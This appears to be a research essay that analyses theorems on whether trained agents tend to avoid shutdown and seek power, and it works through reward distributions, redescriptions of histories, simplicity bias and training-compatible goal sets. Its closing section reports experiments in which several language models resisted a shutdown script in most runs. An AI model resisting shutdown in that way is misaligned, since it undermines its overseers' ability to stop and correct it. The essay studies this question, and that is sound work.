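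A follow-up post, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, used Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. It describes training 50 agents with random rewards only in the states that end an episode, and 50 with random rewards throughout. This time the classifier could separate the two groups. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, report similar success when the sparse group had substantial rewards in 1 per cent of the game's 500 states. They gave the other 99 per cent small random rewards to avoid many policies performing about equally well, which removed the exact ties that dominate the shutdown calculation.

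The post's classifier rated agents trained on Taxi's ordinary reward as sparse, at least up to about 10,000 episodes of training, whereas Xu and Rivera's rated them as strongly dense. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because the taxi can earn its large delivery reward only once, while an agent with random rewards on a few states can return to them repeatedly. They also altered some policies so that the taxi stayed put less often, and their classifier rated these as even more strongly dense. This would make sense if agents with sparse rewards tend to find a good state and stay there, but they call these tests inconclusive.

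None of these experiments gives the agent a choice between shutdown and a larger set of final states. Adding one inescapable state to the ten-state environments would provide that choice. Experimenters could then vary the number of rewards and record how often entering that state was strictly better than avoiding it, strictly worse or equally good.

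## Independent over states or over histories

Smooth, feature-based and sparse reward functions all assign rewards to states, but a goal can also depend on how the agent got there. A customer may want a parcel delivered, but not by a driver who ran three red lights. A history is the full sequence of events from the first step to the last. If every history has its own independent reward, the preference for staying on can disappear, even though the agent can do the same things as before.

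### Adding a log to every state

You can redescribe any environment so that each state includes a log of all the agent's past actions. The log affects nothing else, but different sequences of actions now always lead to different states, so the map of states becomes a tree. An MDP normally offers the same actions in every state, even in an absorbing state, where without the log they all lead back to that state, so every point in the tree has the same number of branches.

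Suppose a robot first chooses between shutting down and staying on, and then presses a left or right button three times. If it is on, each of the eight sequences of presses leads to a different final state. If it is off, the buttons do nothing. There are sixteen complete histories, eight for each first action. The robot maximises average reward, so only the reward at the end matters.

If the rewards are continuous and IID over complete histories, each of the sixteen histories is equally likely to be the best. Eight of them end in shutdown, so shutdown is optimal half the time. If the rewards are instead IID over final states, those eight histories share one reward, which leaves nine independent rewards and makes shutdown optimal 1/9 of the time. With twenty button presses instead of three, shutdown is still optimal half the time when rewards are IID over histories, but only about one time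 in a million when they are IID over final states.

Tarsney's symmetry condition gives 1/2 if his outcomes include the agent's idle button presses and 1/9 if they don't. Exchangeability doesn't determine which figure is right, just as it didn't for the robot on the factory floor.

### State-based rewards are correlated over histories

Both calculations use the same sixteen histories and differ only in how the rewards are correlated. When rewards are IID over final states, the rewards of two histories have a correlation of 1 if the histories end in the same state and 0 if they don't. So the original result already depends on correlations between the rewards of different histories. Smooth rewards are an intermediate case, because they also allow partial correlation between the rewards of histories that end in similar states.

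The same holds for agents that discount. In a deterministic environment, let f and f′ be the discounted visit distributions of two histories. If state rewards are IID with variance 1, the covariance between the two histories' values is f·f′, which is larger when they spend more discounted time in the same states. For smooth rewards with covariance matrix K, the covariance is fᵀKf′. If every history had its own independent value, the covariance between the values of any two different histories would be zero.

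A goal can also depend on both the final state and the history that leads to it. Suppose a history's reward is the sum of two independent normal parts, one for its final state and one for the history itself, with a total variance of 1. For the robot with three button presses, the chance that shutdown is optimal changes as follows.

| Share of the variance due to the final state | Shutdown is optimal |
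|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 1 | 11% |

These figures follow directly from the definitions and are not a published result. They show that shutdown can be optimal well under half the time even if the robot gives some weight to its route.

### The exchange between Ofer and Turner

A commenter named Ofer raised the problem of redescription with Turner, who quotes the objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Ofer imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the environment becomes a tree with constant branching, and every state has the same POWER under IID rewards. Ofer concludes that POWER depends on arbitrary choices unless the reward distribution is chosen well.

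The claim about POWER needs a small qualification for trees that end after a fixed number of steps, where states near the end have less POWER because they have fewer options left. But states at the same depth have equal POWER, and those are the states an agent compares when it chooses an action. In the robot example with uniform rewards, a patient agent has POWER 1/2 after shutting down and 8/9 after staying on. Once the state includes the log and every complete history gets its own reward draw, both are 8/9.

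Turner accepts the mathematics but replies that an IID distribution over the original states is no longer IID when you carry it over to the tree. Every reward function it can produce ignores the log, which is unusual, so the distribution imposes a lot of structure on the new states. The carried-over distribution gives the same optimality probabilities as before. The agent's behaviour changes only if you discard the old distribution and draw a new reward for every log.

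Ofer finds it absurd that adding an action log that affects nothing should make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner answers that it does disappear for most goals over states that include the log, because a reward that depends on the log can favour any sequence of actions. For example, a reward for logs that begin with a counterclockwise circuit of the level would make Pac-Man start that way. Some rewards over ordinary game states would have the same effect, but they are much harder to write down. Turner still expects instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people might give an agent are structured.

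Turner is right that the redescription alone changes no behaviour. But his defence relies on knowing that goals ignore the log, which is information about goals and not about the environment. That supports Ofer's original point that the reward distribution has to be well chosen.

The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* doesn't avoid this, even though it holds for every reward distribution. It is based on counting rearrangements of rewards among states, and adding the log changes which rearrangements are possible. In the robot's tree, swapping the eight shutdown histories one for one with the eight others turns every reward function that strictly favours shutdown into one that strictly favours staying on, and vice versa. Each orbit therefore contains equally many of both.

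### Actions, observations and final states

Turner has also compared goals over different kinds of history. In his example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of fifty steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions no longer affect what it sees. Suppose the image has four pixels and the first move must flip either the first pixel or the second.

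| What the rewards are independent over | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Dying is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 50% |
| Sequences of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | about one in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Final images | 1 | 8 | 11% |

The last row differs from Turner's count because only half of the sixteen images are possible at the last step. Every step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even. Turner lists all sixteen images as endings for the surviving agent, which would make dying optimal for one reward function in seventeen.

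Describing the possibilities less finely can therefore strengthen or weaken the preference for survival. Leaving out the actions merges all the histories of a dead agent, which makes survival overwhelmingly favoured. Keeping only the final image also merges most of the survivor's histories, which weakens the preference again.

Turner suggests that a random goal over sequences of observations might be far more dangerous than a random reward function over states. That would follow if the value of each sequence were independent of the others, but then two fifty-frame films that differ by one pixel in one frame would have unrelated values. If instead the values are normally distributed, those of any two films in which the agent survives have a correlation of 0.9, and the value of the film in which it dies is independent of them, then dying is optimal about 0.4 per cent of the time. That is still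 rare, but it is about 10²⁷ times as likely as when all the values are independent.

### Does the agent's design fix the states?

Turner denies that the choice of states is up to the modeller. His post *MDPs are not subjective* (the version on his own website) starts with an environment in which going down leads to one final state and going right leads to three. With IID rewards, going right is optimal three-quarters of the time for an agent that maximises average reward. A sceptic could say that the single state below is really a million states that look alike to us, in which case going down would nearly always be optimal.

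Turner says he once accepted this objection but now thinks it is wrong. Engineers who train an agent decide what it receives as input and which actions it can take. These choices and the environment's dynamics determine the MDP, provided that the agent's next input depends only on its current input and action. The claim that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is secretly "5 googolplex" different states is therefore about the agent's inputs, and it is false if the agent sees a single game-over screen.

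Another commenter objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the inputs. An agent could play Pac-Man with three states, for the start, death and living happily ever after. Survival would then lead to no more states than death. Turner replied that there need not be one correct design. To predict what future agents will do, you consider the designs that people might use, assign each one a distribution over goals, and work out what follows. He finds it plausible that the choice of design makes little difference in practice, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

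This answers the objection that the states are imaginary, but it doesn't justify assuming independence. If a program calculates the reward from the final screen alone, two histories that end on the same screen must get the same final reward. That doesn't determine how the rewards for two different screens are related, even if the screens differ by only one uneaten dot. We can therefore infer from an agent's inputs which rewards must be equal, but not which are independent.

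Inputs can also include a log, as in Ofer's example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written. Ofer and Turner agree that if the chatbot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window, the conversation is a tree with constant branching, and IID rewards over conversations favour no particular kind of message. Ofer objects that a capable chatbot might still take over computers to increase the customer's payments, but Turner points out that this concerns one particular goal, not most goals over text.

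### When the world keeps its own log

Ofer argues that a detailed enough description of the physical world needs no added log. In a deterministic environment with reversible laws, the complete state at any moment determines everything before it, including the agent's actions (unless two actions have exactly the same effect). If someone burns a letter, the exact positions of the ash, smoke and air molecules still depend on what was written in it. Independence over states described in this much detail is therefore independence over histories.

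Turner makes much the same point about environments of this kind that the agent can observe fully, and adds that the argument fails if the agent sees only part of the state. The case for treating states as the natural unit therefore gets weaker as states describe the world more completely. It is strongest when the agent sees a coarse summary of the world, in which many different pasts look the same, and the agent's goal depends only on that summary.

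They disagreed about what happens after shutdown. Ofer compared the log to footage from a security camera in the robot's room. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the footage, whereas the imagined log keeps listing its choices. If the log stops at shutdown, the robot with three button presses has only one shutdown history, and shutdown is again optimal 1/9 of the time, even with IID rewards over histories.

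Ofer then proposed an agent that is confined to a box instead of destroyed, so it can still move but can't affect anything outside. If the box is a tiny part of the world, the agent matters no more to everyone else than a destroyed one would, yet its choices still produce as many different histories as before. As with Thorstad's Dreamland, you can't tell from the number of these histories how much their value differs under the agent's goal.

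### What would support independence over states

States have no special claim to independence, but facts about an agent can support treating the reward as a function of the state:

- Its reward or goal is calculated from the present state, and the state contains no record of the route.
- People specified the goal as a result to achieve, such as a full warehouse, and not as a way of behaving, such as never deceiving a customer.
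- It gives up nothing to reach the same final state by one route instead of another.

An experimenter could check the last of these by offering an agent two routes to the same ending and making one slightly harder. If the agent always takes the easier route, whichever that is, its goal probably ignores the other differences between them. If it takes the harder route to avoid lying, its goal depends on more than the final state.

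Evidence of this kind would justify giving all the robot's shutdown histories the same reward. Deriving exactly 1/9 also requires the rewards for the nine final states to be exchangeable, and an agent can be indifferent between routes even when they are not.

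## From random rewards to simple and trained goals

Goals that a developer can state in one sentence and goals that a system learns in training are both atypical draws from every reward distribution considered so far. Smoothness, sparsity and shared features each capture part of what makes a stated goal simple. Training adds information about the states the agent visited, which carries over to unvisited states only if the rewards of different states are related.

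### Smooth and sparse goals need not be simple

One measure of a goal's simplicity is the length of its shortest description in some fixed language. By that measure, "white squares are worth 1 and black squares −1" is a very simple goal for an agent on a checkerboard floor, but it is far from smooth. Every pair of neighbouring squares has rewards of opposite sign, whereas if rewards were drawn using a squared-exponential kernel, with neighbours a tenth of a length scale apart, a given pair would have opposite signs in about 3 per cent of draws.

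The difference affects the value of options. If you don't know which colour the agent likes, a single square is worth 0 on average. A choice between two neighbouring squares is worth 1, because the agent can always pick the colour it likes, and adding more squares doesn't increase that value. A choice between two squares that touch only at a corner is worth 0, because they are the same colour. Under the smooth kernel, by contrast, the nearest squares add the least value to a choice.

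The opposite case is a floor where the reward has thousands of gentle bumps and hollows with random centres and heights. Reward changes gradually everywhere, but you can't describe the pattern without listing the bumps. If the heights have mean zero and you keep adding bumps of width w while shrinking their heights, the sum approaches a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale √2·w. A typical draw from that process is smooth but complicated. On a floor 100 length scales square, even a rough description takes about one number for each patch one length scale square, or 10,000 in all. Smooth rewards are simple only over distances much shorter than one length scale, where they are nearly sloping planes.

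Sparse rewards don't have to be simple either. If ten states out of a million have a reward of 1, the rest have 0, and the ten follow no pattern, it takes about 178 bits to specify them. That is far less than the million bits needed for an arbitrary pattern of zeros and ones, but much more than it takes to specify a rule like "whenever the lamp is on".

Feature-based rewards come closest to the ordinary idea of a simple goal, but only if the features themselves are simple. A reward that depends on a single feature can still be complex. For example, a robot's reward might depend only on the number of parcels in the places on a thousand-page list.

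### What a preference for short descriptions does to the count

The obvious alternative is to use a reward distribution that makes simpler rewards more likely. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes Ray Solomonoff's classic way to do this, in which a program's probability falls exponentially with its length. If each extra bit halves the probability, a goal that takes 20 bits to describe is about a thousand times as likely as one that takes 30.

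Such a distribution is not exchangeable, because swapping the rewards of two states can turn a simple goal into a complicated one. Suppose each goal is to reach one particular outcome, and there are 1,024 running outcomes plus shutdown. If all 1,025 descriptions are equally long, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/1,025. But if the language encodes shutdown as "0" and each running outcome as "1" followed by ten more bits, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/2 and each running outcome with probability 1/2,048. Doubling the number of running outcomes adds a bit to each of their descriptions and leaves shutdown's probability at 1/2.

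The same thing happens to the swapping argument. You can describe a swapped goal as the original goal plus an instruction to exchange shutdown's reward with that of state number i. If there are n states to choose from, naming one takes about log₂ n bits, on top of some fixed number c for the rest of the instruction. Each swapped goal is then guaranteed at least 1/(n·2^c) of the original's probability, and the n swapped goals together at least 1/2^c. The number of options has cancelled out. With c = 10, the guarantee is only that goals favouring staying on are at least a thousandth as probable as goals favouring shutdown. (This is a lower limit, and the true ratio may be far higher. Neither calculation seems to be a published result about power-seeking.)

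Which outcomes have short descriptions depends on the language. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* calls this the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, since on finite data you can choose a programming language to fit any measure of simplicity. A simplicity prior therefore requires an assumption about which concepts the language can express briefly, in place of one about which states an agent values alike.

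### Random neural networks as Gaussian processes

For a system built from neural networks, the architecture and the learning method might settle that question. The best-known exact result concerns wide networks before any training. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and random weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) · [v₁h(w₁·x) + … + v_N h(w_N·x)].

Here x is the input, w₁ to w_N are the units' input weights, h is the function that each unit applies, and v₁ to v_N are the output weights. If all the weights are independent with mean zero, the output is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly normal as N grows, so the network behaves as a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this in the 1990s, and later work extended it to networks with many layers.

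The kernel depends on the architecture. For units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU units), with normal weights and no added constants, two inputs of equal length at an angle θ have outputs with correlation

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

The correlation is 0.88 for inputs 30 degrees apart and 0.32 for inputs at right angles. Each further layer applies the same formula to the previous layer's correlation. For inputs at right angles, the correlation rises to 0.87 after ten hidden layers, so random deep networks of this kind give similar outputs even for quite different inputs.

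Suppose such a network takes a description of a state as input and outputs the reward, which is roughly how one zero-shot reinforcement learning method generates practice goals. If the descriptions of shutdown and a hundred running outcomes are all at right angles to one another, every pair has the same correlation, and shutdown is optimal with probability 1/101 however deep the network is. If the running outcomes are at 30 degrees to one another and shutdown is at 90 degrees to all of them, a network with one hidden layer makes shutdown optimal about 22 per cent of the time. How the inputs encode the outcomes therefore matters as much as the network. For example, a network given only a square's coordinates will hardly ever produce a checkerboard, but one also given the square's colour can produce it easily.

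The theorem has much weaker implications for the goals a network learns. It concerns a function that the network outputs, but most trained agents output actions or text and have no reward function that anyone can read off. It also applies before training and in the limit of infinite width. Training only the output weights in a suitable way then gives the same result as conditioning on the training data. But in the usual version of the limit, the hidden features barely change during training, whereas real networks learn many of their most useful features from the data.

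### Evidence on simplicity bias

Recent work does support a general bias towards simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common architectures and training methods strongly favour structured, compressible functions. It cites Teney and colleagues (2024), who found that most of an untrained network's possible weight settings give functions of a characteristic and often low complexity. It also cites Mingard and colleagues (2025), who found that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, much as in Solomonoff's theory. When they weakened the bias by pushing networks into a "chaotic" regime, the networks generalised worse.

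The explanation is less settled. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that keeping a network's weights small, a standard practice, already acts as a strong preference for short programs. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of a single model, and nobody has proved a comparable link for that. The survey also mentions an argument that the bias of ReLU networks suits images but not data in tables, so it may help with some problems and hurt with others.

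All of this evidence concerns functions from inputs to outputs, and a simple function need not correspond to a simple goal. A thermostat's rule and "repeat the last action" are both simple, but the second may serve no describable goal. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that training picks uniformly among all functions that fit the data, but it doesn't yet show whether "avoid being switched off" is simple for a given system.

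### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the power-seeking theorems without modelling the network. Suppose an agent visits only some states during training. Its training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which its behaviour in those states is optimal. They assume the agent's learned goal is in this set, though it may differ from the reward its developers used.

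The paper's example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set includes both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. When experimenters later moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a terminal state whose reward it collects only once. The other actions lead to further states, some of which are recurrent, meaning the agent can be sure of returning to them repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal for some goal in the set, they swap the rewards of the terminal state and a recurrent state. The agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Krakovna and Kramar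 argue that the swapped goal fits the training data as well as the original, because both states are new to the agent.

With n suitable recurrent states there are n such swaps, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown or are indifferent. A recurrent state is suitable if a policy that keeps returning to it has an expected discounted number of visits above 1, so a more patient agent has more suitable states.

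The paper lists six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- That goal is a uniform random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares enough about the future.
- It can't get back to any training state from the new one.

The ban on negative rewards matters because the agent receives shutdown's reward only once. If γ = 0.9 and the agent can stay in one recurrent state from the next step on, its discounted number of visits to that state is 10. When both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than ten times the recurrent state's, which happens 5 per cent of the time. When both are uniform between −1 and 0, shutdown is optimal 95 per cent of the time because it ends the losses. In the running example, the agent keeps collecting shutdown's reward forever, so shutdown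 would be optimal 50 per cent of the time for both ranges.

### Where the proof needs interchangeable states

The result depends mainly on the uniform draw, which makes a goal and its swapped version equally likely, so nothing the agent experienced can favour one unseen state over another. As in the shutdown choice, exchangeable rewards would work as well as independent ones, provided they remain exchangeable given what happened in training. This condition fails when one unseen state resembles the training states more than another does.

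The proof also requires the swapped goal to stay in the set, which the listed assumptions don't guarantee. They prevent the agent from returning from the new state to a training state, but not from going from a training state to the new one. Suppose that in training the agent settled in a state with a reward of 1 per step, although it could have gone through a door to the new state. Let γ = 0.9 and let the new state have a reward of 0. If shutdown gives a reward of 5 once and the recurrent state beyond the door gives 0, going through the door is worth 4.05 and staying put is worth 9. Staying is optimal, so this goal is in the set. After the swap, the recurrent state gives a reward of 5 at every step, so going through the door is worth 40.5. Staying is no longer optimal, so the swapped goal is not in the set.

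Here the training record rules out exactly the goals that value the running option highly. If the two unseen rewards are initially uniform between 0 and 5, ruling those goals out raises the chance that shutdown is optimal from 5 to 22.5 per cent. The problem doesn't arise if the unseen states were out of reach during training, as new levels of a game usually are.

### Training as conditioning on a smooth prior

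A Gaussian process allows training to say something about states the agent never saw. Suppose that before training all rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, with a squared-exponential kernel, and that training then fixes the reward of one state at y. A new running option has correlation k with the training state. Given y, its reward is normal with mean ky and variance 1 − k². Suppose shutdown was never visited and lies so far from the training state that its reward still has mean 0 and variance 1, and that it is also independent of the running option. For an average-reward agent,

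P(staying on is optimal) = Φ(ky/√(2 − k²)).

This is a standard calculation, but no power-seeking paper seems to contain it. With independent rewards, k = 0 and the answer is 50 per cent whatever happened in training, as a uniform draw over unseen states would also give. With smooth rewards, the answer depends on what the agent learned and how far it is from home:

| Distance of the running option from the training state | Trained reward +1 | Trained reward −1 | Trained reward +1, and a similar shutdown also worth +1 |
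|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 length scales | 79% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 length scale | 68% | 32% | 38% |
| 2 length scales | 54% | 46% | 25% |

In the first column of results, the agent tends to stay on because running resembles something it learned to value, and shutdown doesn't. There is only one running option, so the number of options doesn't explain this tendency. If the trained reward was one standard deviation below average, the same resemblance makes the agent less likely to stay on.

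In the last column, training also included a shutdown with a reward of +1, half a length scale from the shutdown the agent can now choose. If the trained rewards for shutdown and running are equal, shutdown is optimal more than half the time exactly when it is more similar to the earlier shutdown than the running option is to the earlier running state.

With enough running options, staying on can still be optimal more often than not after training on a negative reward. Suppose there are ten running options, each one length scale from the training state and from each other (which requires at least ten dimensions). Staying on is optimal 77 per cent of the time before training, 91 per cent after a trained reward of +1, and 62 per cent after a trained reward of −1.

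Fixing a reward at an exact number assumes more than Krakovna and Kramar do, since the agent's behaviour shows only which states it preferred. Suppose we know only that it chose the training state over one other, independent state. The chance that staying on is optimal is then 1/2 + arcsin(k/2)/π, or 65, 60 and 52 per cent at the three distances. If it chose the training state as the best of ten independent states, the chance at a distance of one length scale is 76 per cent. A competent agent ends up in states that are good by its own standards, so the first column is a better guide to its situation than the second. Developers who want to reverse the effect would do better to add shutdowns that the agent values to its training than to hope that it dislikes running.

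The same method works with features and gives a sensible answer for CoinRun. Suppose the reward is the sum of two weights, one for being at the coin and one for being at the end of the level, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The coin is always at the end of the level in training, so suppose training fixes only the sum of the weights, at 2. Each weight then has mean 1 and variance 1/2. A state with only the coin has a higher reward than a state with neither feature 92 per cent of the time, and the same is true of the end of the level without the coin. Training doesn't determine which of the two the agent prefers, but it makes each likely to have a higher reward than a shutdown state with neither feature.

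### Can any distribution describe what training produces?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the uniform draw, which he calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward, for much the same reason he objected to permuted values in general. He argues that current systems learn what snakes and theft are, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one. He thinks an agent could similarly infer that it should honour a shutdown request it has never seen before.

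This criticism of the uniform draw succeeds, but similarity is not in itself reassuring. It lets an agent carry over respect for shutdown requests, if it has learned any, but also a preference for finished tasks, even to new situations where shutdown would leave the task unfinished. Which tendency is stronger depends on what training contained. Thorstad accepts that present training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would be worthwhile, but he denies that the theorem gives any evidence of this.

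His confidence that good values carry over rests partly on how language models answer questions. In his paper on instrumental convergence, he asks GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refuses and gives moral reasons. This is evidence that it has the relevant concepts, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task when nobody is asking it about ethics.

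Turner (2024) criticises this whole style of argument, including his own part in it. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* includes an example, taken from an essay by other critics, of a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. If training picked uniformly among all functions that fit the examples, the network would get about one in 20,000 unseen problems right. The trained network does generalise, so the uniform assumption gives the wrong prediction. Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them, and says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

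Turner thinks a sound version of the argument would have to count settings of the network's parameters, because many settings may produce one function while very few produce another. Work on simplicity bias studies this kind of count, but he argues that nobody understands parameter space well enough to say how much of it leads to dangerous goals. His memo is about language models that get pretraining and light fine-tuning. He explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, so the memo can't settle the question for those systems.

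Turner's other reservation is that a trained network may not end up pursuing reward, or anything else that a reward function describes well. In the algorithms that developers use to fine-tune language models, the reward mainly controls how strongly each action changes the network's parameters. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* now acknowledges in a footnote that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals.

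Turner raised both points with Krakovna in an online discussion of her result. His evidence was a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner during training. Most goals in the training-compatible set give no reason to head for that corner or look for cheese in a new maze. Turner had predicted that the network would do some of both, and it did. Krakovna agreed that the set can't be used to predict how a network generalises overall, but maintained that it can still be used to predict a tendency to seek power. She also expected motives like the maze network's to produce that tendency, because power helps with so many of them. Turner said he too still expected agentic systems to show instrumental convergence, but that her result gave no valid argument for it.

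Another participant answered the point about reward by saying that an agent can behave optimally for some reward function without representing it internally. Turner replied that you can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, and that the test is whether it predicts behaviour in advance.

That is the right test, and the uniform draw fails it in the maze. But the maze doesn't count against every distribution over goals. If we replace the coin with cheese and the end of the level with the corner, the two-feature calculation for CoinRun also predicts an attraction to both the cheese and the corner. To get this prediction, whoever uses the model has to specify which features the network is likely to track. Krakovna's reply has the same gap. A tendency to seek power has to come from the particular motives that training produces, but her theorem treats all motives that fit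 the training data as equally likely.

Tarsney thinks that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to instrumental convergence, because instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for a wide range of goals. He expects his own results to predict behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts from an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is, rather than how common each goal is. In the Gaussian-process example, this means finding how far a new shutdown can be from the ones in training before the agent starts to prefer running. If a running option lies one length scale from a state with the same trained reward, the limit is also one length scale.

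Some direct evidence comes from trained systems. Thorstad discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other reduced its rate to 2 per cent. In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply.

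One sentence in the instructions can thus move some of these models from nearly always resisting to almost never resisting, although their options stay the same. A count of final states can't explain that change. The change fits an agent that has learned both to finish tasks and to follow instructions, and whose behaviour depends on whether the situation is more like finishing a task or following an instruction. It doesn't show whether the models value staying on for its own sake. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the power-seeking theorems, leaves open the empirical question of whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.
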